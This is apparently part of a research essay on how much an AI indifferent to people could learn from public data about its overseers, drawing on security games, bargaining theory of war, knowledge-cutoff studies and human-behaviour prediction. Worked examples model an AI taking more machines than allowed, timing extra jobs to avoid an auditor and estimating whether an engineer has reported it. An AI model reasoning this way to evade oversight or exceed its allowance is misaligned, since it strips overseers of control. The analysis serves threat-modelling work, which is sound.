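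Conitzer examines what happens when an attacker can observe only some of a defender's actions, as when the defender uses both uniformed and undercover officers. In his example, the defender's payoff is 2 if the attacker can observe nothing, 6.5 if it can observe everything, and 3.5 if it can't tell certain actions apart. The defender can build a reputation only for what the attacker can see. Where two actions look the same, the attacker will expect her to take whichever suits her better, so it needs to understand her motives as well as her past actions.

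In a standard security game, the attacker knows the defender's policy but must guess which targets are guarded today. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) study what happens if the attacker also learns whether one particular target is guarded today.

The example has four targets and two guards. If the attacker strikes a guarded target, the defender's payoff is 1 for targets 1 and 2, and 2 for targets 3 and 4. If the target is unguarded, her payoff is −2 for targets 1 and 2, and −1 for targets 3 and 4. Without a leak, her best policy is to guard targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. Her expected payoff is then 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

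Suppose she does this by sending the guards to targets 1 and 2 together on two-thirds of days, and to 3 and 4 on the rest. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 can infer that 3 and 4 are empty and attack one of them, which gives the defender −1. If it sees no guard there, it attacks target 1, which gives her −2. Her expected payoff falls to −4/3. Since the attacker gains what the defender loses, seeing whether target 1 is guarded today is worth 4/3 to an attacker who already knows the policy perfectly.

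The defender can reduce the damage by changing which targets she guards together. If she keeps the same coverage of each target but spreads it over all six possible pairs, she gets −8/9. The best she can do is −1/3, by keeping one guard at target 1 every day and varying only the other guard's position. The attacker then learns nothing by looking at target 1, but the defender has only one guard left for the other targets.

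Xu and colleagues also tested simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, and a game based on payoff data from the Los Angeles airport. Even when information about only one target leaked, the defender's payoff fell sharply. A defender who planned for leaks lost about half as much as one using a conventional policy in the simulated games, and about 65% as much in the airport game. Leaks did more harm when the attacker could choose which target to inspect.

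These losses come from models in which an attack is instantaneous, so the defender can't move guards to stop it. If the attack takes time, as in some models of patrolling robots, an attacker might know where every guard is and still fail. Undisclosed current facts are therefore most valuable to an adversary that can finish its attack before people respond.

### Why neither side can simply ask

Two sides with conflicting goals can often negotiate, unlike the guards and attackers in these models. Each would then benefit from knowing how strong and determined the other is, but *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) shows why it may be impossible to find out by asking.

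Fearon starts from the fact that war is costly. Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each side. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, so rational states should be able to agree on one. More generally, suppose one side wins with probability p, and war costs that side a and the other side b, measured as fractions of the whole. Both then prefer to war any peaceful division that gives the first side a fraction between p − a and p + b. This assumes that they can divide what they are fighting over and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

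Agreement may become impossible if they disagree about who would win. If each is sure of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon argues that strictly rational agents can disagree this way only if at least one has private information, because two such agents who knew the same facts would reach the same estimate.

Private information about the costs of war can also lead to fighting. Suppose each side still has an even chance of winning and a war would cost A $20, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. B will accept at least $30 if war would cost it $20, or at least $5 if war would cost it $45. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

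If A offers $30, B accepts whether its costs are high or low, and A keeps $70. If A offers $5, B accepts only if its costs are high, which leaves A with $95. If B's costs are low, it goes to war, and the war is worth $30 to A. The lower offer is better for A on average if A thinks the probability that B's costs are high is above 8/13, or about 62%. In that case both sides act rationally and still go to war whenever B's costs are low.

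A could ask B about its costs, but B would gain $25 by claiming that they are low, whether or not this is true. A therefore can't rely on B's word alone. This is why Fearon's explanation for such wars combines private information with incentives to misrepresent it.

An indifferent AI would be limited in what it could learn from public statements about how people would respond to it, because someone who wanted to deter it would have a reason to sound determined even if she wasn't. It might learn more by watching what people do, especially when bluffing would mean giving up something they value.

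*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. If that is right, an adversary could know a great deal about people and still be unable to predict whether a particular confrontation will end in fighting.

Better information also does nothing about Fearon's other main cause of war, the commitment problem. Two sides may agree about their strengths and know of a deal they both prefer to war, but one may expect the other to break it later.

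### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies this theory to AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. A war would destroy resources that both sides could use, so there should usually be a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein argues that AI and humanity would be unusually likely to fail to reach one.

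One of his reasons is that they would probably disagree about who would win. Test scores for AI systems don't translate into chances of victory, there has never been a war of this kind, and people can't easily see how AI systems reach their decisions. This uncertainty would make bluffing more effective. He also expects some people to see no need to bargain with AI because they are so sure it will remain docile.

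Most of these points concern what people don't know about AI. An AI could understand people well and still end up in a war because people had misjudged its strength. To foresee that, it would need to know how strong they currently believed it was. Correcting their mistake might be difficult, since a weak AI would also have a reason to claim that it was strong.

Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems might draw different conclusions because they analyse data differently. This isn't a rationalist explanation in Fearon's strict sense, which requires agents with the same information to agree, but Goldstein's looser assumption may be more realistic for two very different kinds of mind.

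His other reasons are commitment problems. If AI systems keep getting stronger, people may not trust them to respect a deal once they could demand more, so they may prefer to fight early. Agreeing on an off-switch would be especially hard, because an AI that accepted one would have less power in any later dispute. AI and humanity may also lack shared reference points for limiting a war. Human armies can spare each other's cities, but an AI may have no cities for people to spare. An AI with perfect information about people would still face both problems.

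Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and increasing trade so that both sides have more to lose from conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the idea of trade and argue for giving AI systems basic private-law rights. They stress that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways even with these rights.

A common objection is that people could not bargain with an advanced AI. One reader, commenting on *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on the web forum LessWrong, compares the danger to a hurricane or an asteroid, and doubts that learning to negotiate with humans would do much to help ants survive. Goldstein partly agrees, and restricts his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power, since models of war don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

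Fearon's formula shows why the restriction matters. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a conflict and would lose the equivalent of only 1% of what is at stake by fighting, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 98%. A bargain would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 2%. The AI would also lose little by misjudging them.

### Where the models may not fit

In the airport models, a single attacker strikes once, and the defender follows a fixed policy and knows the attacker's payoffs. Each of these assumptions affects how much an AI would need to know.

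The proof that the attacker must eventually stop watching assumes that the defender's policy is fixed. Suppose instead that the defender has a 5% chance each day of replacing her policy with an unrelated one. A two-week-old observation then has slightly less than an even chance of describing the current policy. Even if the attacker has watched every day for years, only about 20 of its observations, on average, will come from the current policy. New observations therefore keep their influence, contrary to what the proof requires, and an attacker that isn't ready to act may have to keep watching just to keep its knowledge current. The defender might also change her policy because she notices the surveillance, but the models count detection only as part of the cost of surveillance.

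An attacker that strikes only once can use what it learns only once, whereas an AI pursuing a ten-year goal could use the same knowledge for many decisions, which would justify more observation. In the earlier example, where the attacker stopped after at most 30 observations, the maximum would rise to 345 if the same beliefs could guide ten equally valuable attacks. But people would probably change their policy after the first attack, so the AI couldn't count on using its knowledge ten times.

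The attacker in these models also cannot choose to leave the targets alone. An indifferent AI might be able to, such as by keeping to its own machines in the 10-or-100 example. It would then study people partly to decide whether to do anything they might oppose, and it could need far more or far fewer observations.

The assumption about payoffs matters mainly to the defender, who can't predict where an attacker will strike without knowing what it wants, and people may not know an AI's final goal. It also isn't safe to assume that the two sides would reach an equilibrium. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that can make commitments when they bargain, and it doesn't imply that they would play a Nash equilibrium.

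More than two parties may also be involved. Several AI systems could share what they observe, or one could attack early and alert people to the rest. A company, its staff, a regulator and a court may all be able to intervene, each with its own policy and private information, so even if an AI knew exactly what one of them would do, another could still stop it.

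## Measurements: how quickly knowledge of people and institutions goes out of date

An attacker whose target keeps changing has to keep watching it, and how often depends on how quickly old observations lose their value. The 5% daily chance of a new guard policy was invented. Language models learn mainly from text, and researchers have measured how quickly their knowledge goes out of date, at least for public facts.

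### Why a model's knowledge has a date

Developers train a model on a large body of text and then release it. The model's parameters store what it learned, and they normally stay fixed after release. They can't reflect events that happened after the text was collected, so the model has a knowledge cutoff. To find out about later events, it has to search the web, read what somebody gives it, or observe the events through its tools.

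A model's cutoff is often many months in the past by the time people use it. *Re-Search* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4, and *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gives December 2025 for GPT-5.5. In early October 2026, these cutoffs were therefore nine to fifteen months old.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement of how much such a delay worsens a model's predictions. They trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One model's training text included only documents published up to September 2017, while the other's also included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well each model predicted, word by word, articles from 2018 and 2019 that were in neither training set.

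The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On a large collection of news, the outdated model scored 21.33, 16% higher than the up-to-date model's 18.38. The difference was about 6% on a smaller news collection and 8% on scientific abstracts. The difference grew as the test articles got further in time from the end of training.

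These averages include every word, and most words in a news story don't depend on the year. To test facts that do, Lazaridou and colleagues took models whose training data ended in different years, from 2012 onwards, and asked them 438 questions about who held various government posts in 2019. Models with older data were substantially less accurate.

Making the outdated model 60% larger improved its predictions but didn't slow their decline. By late 2019, the smaller up-to-date model predicted better. Both models were tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model has less need for recent information.

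A stated cutoff can also make a model's knowledge look more recent than it is. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested models on monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. The paper defines a model's effective cutoff as the month whose versions the model predicted best. The RedPajamas models were trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but their effective cutoff was in 2019.

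Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old text, and the filters that developers use to remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. A model may therefore see the old version of a fact many times and the new version only once or twice.

### How much search repairs

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 21.5% correctly without internet access, 74% with up to five searches and five page visits per question, and 90% with OpenAI's own search system. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking went from 10% without internet access to 84.5% with it.

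Some of the correct answers without search were good guesses. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock that drug smugglers allegedly used. Several models correctly answered the CIA. Zhang and colleagues attribute these answers to the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff stated for any of the models they tested. The facts included company appointments, sports transfers and revised drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range, gave the current answer to 23.3% of open questions. With its normal web search, it got 93.5% right. Both figures exclude questions it declined to answer. Because the researchers deliberately chose only facts that had changed, the 23.3% measures how many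 of the changes Luna could guess or work out, not how much of its knowledge was out of date.

The remaining errors often occurred even though the right answer was available. In August 2026, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. When Walters and colleagues gave several models the same saved search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date if the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% if it opened a page and cited it. This is a correlation, but a further test suggests that reading the page matters. One model, Gemma-4-31b, accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

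Search helps less when a question requires more reasoning. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on such questions from 48.6% to 70.1%. To find out why models still failed, they reran the questions with only the documents needed for the answer, then added back the other retrieved pages. The two best models failed mainly because of conflicting information. They could often answer correctly from the needed documents alone, but went wrong when the other pages were included. Choosing the newest page wasn't always enough, because a recent page might concern a different country or repeat an old claim.

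Hu and colleagues also checked the benchmarks' own answers. When these were wrong, it was usually because the correct answer had changed since they were written.

A model that has web access and reads carefully can therefore correct most of its outdated knowledge of public facts about institutions by searching regularly, but it can't find information that nobody has published.

### Which facts go out of date first

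In the experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, predictions of proper names and numbers deteriorated fastest, and predictions about politics and sport deteriorated faster than those about lifestyle. There is a similar difference in results on FreshQA, a set of questions that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. Without search, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 72.2% of all FreshQA questions, but only 47.4% of those with fast-changing answers.

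*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measures how long different kinds of Wikipedia content last before an edit replaces them. Category labels, such as "British scientists", never changed in its data. Entries in the fact boxes beside articles had a median life of 3,740 days, or about ten years, and editors replaced only 40% of them. The most volatile kind of content had a median life of 46 days, and editors replaced 94% of it. Some of these edits presumably improved the wording without changing the facts, so the median life of the facts is probably longer than 46 days.

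How far ahead people announce a change also matters. Walters and colleagues point out that nobody can announce a death in advance, while new company officers and quarterly results are partly predictable. A fact may therefore change often without surprising a well-informed reader.

These results suggest that an indifferent AI should check who holds a post more often than how the post works. They provide very little information about undisclosed current facts, because no public record exists from which to measure them. The engineer's suspicion about last night's logs probably goes out of date sooner than the facts recorded on Wikipedia.

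### A model whose knowledge ended on 30 June 2026

Suppose a model can't search the web and its training data ended on 30 June 2026. In early October, someone asks it how people in the United States oversee advanced AI.

An AI whose knowledge ended before 6 July wouldn't know that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that day. According to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), this is the first state law to make the largest AI developers hire independent auditors every year.

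The model could have predicted the signing, however. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, records that the state Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported on 28 May that Pritzker had announced he would sign it. The vote in the state House was unanimous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the legislature sent him the bill on 26 June. A model that knew all this would only have needed to expect a governor to keep a recent public promise about a popular bill.

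Not knowing that the act had been signed would also have made little difference by October, because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement starts a year later. The audits would matter to an AI planning a ten-year calculation, but it would have time to learn about them before they began.

This assumes that the model had learned what happened in May and June. Given what Cheng and colleagues found about old text in training data, it might have learned much more about earlier laws. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the Illinois act is similar to laws that California and New York passed in late 2025, but New York required only a single independent audit. A model that relied on New York's law would understand the Illinois act in general but be wrong about how many audits it requires.

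The AI would have had less warning of what happened in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside it. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, the newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls and external auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

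General knowledge of people would have helped a little here. Companies that face public criticism often make promises before any law requires them to, and their rivals often match those promises. The model might have predicted such promises eventually, but it couldn't have predicted the date, the signatories or the terms.

A web search would supply those details in seconds, but it might not show whether an evaluator has started work, which logs she can read, or whether she noticed anything unusual this morning. For an AI deciding what it can do today, these facts could matter far more than the pledge.

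### When an old observation stops affecting a decision

A fact can lose its value to an agent long before it stops describing the present fairly well. The 10-or-100 example, where the agent chooses between a guaranteed 10 units and a chance of 100, shows how.

Suppose people intervene only when they are vigilant, which is half of the time, so p = 0.5. Each month there is a 5% chance that their vigilance switches on if it was off, or off if it was on. The agent learns whether people are vigilant today but may not act for some months.

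After one month, its observation is still correct with probability 0.95. After two months, the observation is correct if vigilance hasn't switched or has switched twice, which gives 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. In general, the probability that it is still correct after t months is

a = (1 + 0.9ᵗ) / 2.

After t months, the correlation between what the agent saw and the present situation is 0.9ᵗ. It starts at 1 and approaches 0 as the observation becomes useless. It falls to one half when t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 months.

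To calculate the value of the observation, suppose first that the agent acts on what it saw. Half of the time it saw no vigilance, so it takes more machines and expects 100a units. The other half of the time it saw vigilance, so it keeps to its own machines and gets 10. Its expected payoff is therefore 50a + 5. An agent that knew nothing would take the machines and expect 50, so the observation is worth

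50a + 5 − 50 = 25 × 0.9ᵗ − 20.

The observation is worth 5 units when it is fresh and 2.5 after one month. Its value reaches zero when 0.9ᵗ = 0.8, after about 2.1 months. After that, the formula gives a negative number, but the agent can avoid the loss by ignoring the observation, so the value stays at zero.

| Age of observation (months) | Chance that it is still correct | Correlation with the present | Value to the agent (units) |
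|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 5 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 86.5% | 0.73 | 0 |
| 6 | 76.6% | 0.53 | 0 |
| 12 | 64.1% | 0.28 | 0 |

After three months, the observation is still correct more than 86% of the time. That would help someone betting on whether people were vigilant, but not this agent, which holds back only if it is more than 90% sure that people will intervene. Having seen vigilance three months ago can't make it that sure, so it takes the machines whatever it saw. If the agent looked only once a year and might have to decide at any time, its information would be useful for about two months of the year.

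Old information stays useful longer when the agent's options are closer in expected value. Suppose vigilance has a 9% chance of switching on each month if it is off, and a 1% chance of switching off if it is on. People are then vigilant 90% of the time, and the correlation falls at the same rate as before. But without information, the agent now expects 10 units from either option, so even weak evidence can settle the choice. The observation is worth 9 × 0.9ᵗ units, which halves every 6.6 months and never reaches zero. How often an AI needs new information therefore depends on the decision as well as on how quickly people change.

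### What changes slowly

These calculations assume that vigilance comes and goes within a year or two, but much of what predicts human conduct changes more slowly. Managers disliked losing money and being embarrassed in public ten years ago, and they probably still will in ten years. Staff who skip a tedious check tend to go on skipping it. Even when institutions do change, they can be slow, as the eighteen months between the signing of the Illinois act and its first audit duties show. An AI with an old but good understanding of incentives, habits and institutions could foresee a great deal.

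If the monthly chance of a switch were 0.5% instead of 5%, the agent's observation would keep some value for about 22 months.

The slower decay of predictions about lifestyle and the correct guesses about the CIA provide some indirect evidence for this view. But these studies measured words and facts, and conduct may change at a different rate. Lazaridou and colleagues also found that their outdated model did poorly on terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", around which public attitudes and discussion had changed. Evidently, what people will object to, or demand that institutions act on, can change within a few years.

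Lasting patterns also often describe how people respond to events, so applying them requires current knowledge of those events. An AI that knows people look more closely at a machine after it surprises them would still need to know whether a machine surprised anyone last week.

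## Experiments: how well people can be predicted from public data

An AI that has read widely and searches the web every day could know a lot about people in general and about the rules currently in force. It would still have to use this knowledge to predict what people will do. Researchers have measured how well AI systems predict individuals, groups and public events, and the results differ greatly among the three.

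### One person's answers and choices

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a model can imitate a particular person. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the survey, the test and the games two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person was over time.

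The researchers then gave a language model some information about one participant, withheld that person's answers to the test questions, and told the model to answer those questions as the person would. In the current version of the paper, the model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
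| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts such as age, gender, race and political leaning are the easiest for an AI to find out about an ordinary person from public sources. A model that had only these facts did barely better than guessing the most popular answer for everyone.

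The interviews helped much more, though they aren't public data. But an AI might not need two hours of conversation. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. A chief executive who has given several long public interviews may therefore be easier to predict than an engineer who has given none, although executives are probably more guarded in public than paid research participants are.

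Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a score of 85% on this measure for interview-based agents. For comparison, always predicting the most common answer would score 75% in the table above.

The extra information did not help with the money games, in which participants decided how much to share with others, whether to trust them and whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players chose the most profitable option more often than real people did.

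Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An engineer deciding whether to report an AI to her manager also has something at stake, so her decision may be more like the games than the survey.

Predicting how people's lives will go is harder still. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested such predictions on data from a study that had followed several thousand US families since a child's birth. The 160 teams had almost 13,000 variables about the families, collected up to the child's ninth year, from which to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main carer lost a job.

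The best entries explained about 20% of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes. Predicting the average for everyone would explain 0%. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

Newer methods might do better, since the teams worked before today's language models existed and had only a few thousand families to learn from. But a lot can happen to a family in six years, and data collected when a child is nine can't include an employer closing when she is fourteen. An AI with a ten-year goal would have the same problem predicting its overseers, however much it had read about them.

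### How groups respond on average

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because individual differences partly cancel out. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 US survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. Such experiments typically show different messages to different people and compare their answers. The researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate how various Americans would respond to each message, then calculated the difference between the simulated groups' responses.

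The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasts did. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, has slightly different totals, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In that version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. The correlation was lower for a separate set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of experts' combined forecasts.

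*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions for one experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

Correlation measures how well a model separates larger effects from smaller ones, but not whether the sizes are right. The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4's estimates in the *Nature* paper were about twice as large as the real effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2 when based on demographic facts and 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys.

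If an AI were choosing between two ways of asking the public to accept a larger data centre, a simulation of this kind could probably predict which request would cause less alarm. It would be unreliable for judging whether the difference is big enough to matter.

Models are also less accurate when the effect of one circumstance depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a strange entry in the logs might cause little concern in a normal week but a great deal in the week after an accident elsewhere. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

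Later work has improved the methods. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, which uses no interviews, correctly predicted the direction of differences between social groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

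The same paper also measures how many answers would have to change for a predicted distribution to match the real one. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% would have to change for the system's predictions, compared with 5.6% when the national result was used as the prediction. Most of the accuracy came from knowing what the country as a whole thought. An AI could get this from recent polls, but they would help less when an issue is too new for anyone to have polled people about it. Bickley expects simulations to be weakest on emerging issues and fast-moving events.

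### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual choices in psychology experiments rather than survey answers. One such choice is which of two slot machines a participant will play next. They built a model called Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on text versions of 160 experiments, which included more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants.

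Researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice a person actually makes. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, which means it typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

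Centaur also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed an experiment's story or gave participants three slot machines instead of the two used in the most similar experiments in its training data. But for each prediction, it was given the choices that the same person had already made in the experiment. An AI predicting its overseers would need a similar record of their behaviour, much of which would not be public.

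Other researchers dispute what these scores mean. The text given to Centaur describes each task and then lists what the participant did. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the description or replaced it with an instruction always to choose the letter J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks they tested. When they left only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. However, it predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of the context.

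According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is at best a model of behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think.

An indifferent AI wouldn't mind having a bad theory of the mind if its predictions were good, but Liu and Ding's result points to a practical risk. Suppose a company tells its engineers on Monday to stop any job that looks unusual. A model that predicts from habit and gives little weight to instructions would predict that they'll carry on as they did last week.

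Researchers have since begun to test such models further from their training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a second collection of experiments that was absent from the models' training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of human participants to develop theories, then checks them against ten experiments with real people and finds that such theories can hold for humans too. All of these experiments still use laboratory tasks.

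### Forecasting events

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting public events. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still better than AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its changing set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to detect statistically.

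On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. They answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and those whose forecasts stayed closest to the right answer for longest scored the most points.

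The result doesn't prove that AI can beat the world's best forecasters, who weren't necessarily among the human entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. But this level of skill isn't expensive to build, since the winning system's developer says he spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on it.

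Much of the advantage comes from reading public material that people don't have time for. For the tournament, one company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Some companies also use data that isn't freely available. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one of these companies gives a large American company likely scenarios for how its industry will be regulated. An AI indifferent to humans would want very similar forecasts.

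All forecasters become less accurate as they look further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. A forecaster at one of the AI companies thinks human judgment is still better than AI over several years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

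An AI deciding what to do also needs answers to conditional questions. It may care less about whether a regulator will inspect the data centre by March than about whether the regulator will do so if the AI takes more machines. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article believe that AI has improved since then but is still behind the best human forecasters.

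### One official on one day

Suppose 30% of engineers who see something odd in the logs report it the same day. Out of 1,000 such engineers, about 300 will report it, and the number will nearly always be between 270 and 330. An AI could therefore predict closely how many will report it. Its best guess about any one engineer would be that she won't, and that guess would be wrong 30% of the time.

Knowing more about her would help only if engineers differ from each other in stable ways. Her record would predict whether she reports if some engineers always do and others never do, but it would add nothing if every engineer has the same 30% chance of reporting, depending on how busy she is that afternoon. People are probably somewhere in between. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks, even though nothing depended on what they said.

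Suppose that, in the 10-or-100 example, an AI could predict with 73% accuracy whether its overseers would intervene, about the same accuracy as the best simulation without special training achieved on the survey. If they intervene half of the time, these predictions would be worth nothing, since even an 80% forecast was worthless in that case. If they intervene 90% of the time, the predictions would be worth 4.1 units, a little less than half the value of knowing for certain. Survey questions are very different from decisions to intervene, so the real accuracy could be higher or lower.

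### People who adapt, emergencies and secrets

The people in these experiments had no reason to make the predictions fail, but an overseer might. Suppose the records show that an auditor visits on Mondays four times out of five. An AI that runs its extra jobs only on other days will usually avoid her. If she notices that the machines are always quiet on Mondays, she can start coming on Thursdays, and the old records will mislead the AI. She could also choose her days at random, like the airport police, and then a longer record wouldn't help the AI.

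People aren't always so careful, and those who try to be unpredictable may still repeat or alternate their choices in ways that a model can detect. There is also some evidence that a model can anticipate strategic choices. Binz and colleagues had Centaur take the role of participants guessing other people's moves in four economic games, and it guessed correctly 64% of the time. But the test used an earlier study, so no player could learn of Centaur's guess and change their move.

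Emergencies present another problem because there are few of them to learn from. A psychology experiment may record the same kind of choice thousands of times, whereas an official may have to decide only once in her career whether to close a data centre. Suppose she has dealt with 30 alarms and never ordered a shutdown. Even if she were equally likely to order one every time, this record would be compatible with a chance of almost 10% at the next alarm. The next alarm may also be far more serious than any before it.

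Predictions about secrets are difficult to test. Forecasting tournaments need questions whose answers eventually become public, so their results are weak evidence of how well anyone can guess things that stay hidden. Survey participants also have little reason to lie, but overseers may misstate their intentions to deter an AI.

### What public data can supply

An AI can learn a lot about people in general from public data. Models trained mostly on text can predict which of two messages will persuade more Americans about as accurately as a group of human forecasters. The models are less reliable at predicting how large the effect will be, or what people do when money or reputation is at stake.

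Public facts about institutions are easy to look up, but they only partly determine what institutions will do. An AI can now forecast about as well as skilled people when the outcome will become public within a few months. The evidence is weaker for events several years away and for how an institution would respond to the AI's own actions.

An AI can learn hardly any current facts from public data that people haven't disclosed. It may be able to estimate a 30% chance that the engineer has reported what she saw in the logs, but it can't find out from this data whether she has.

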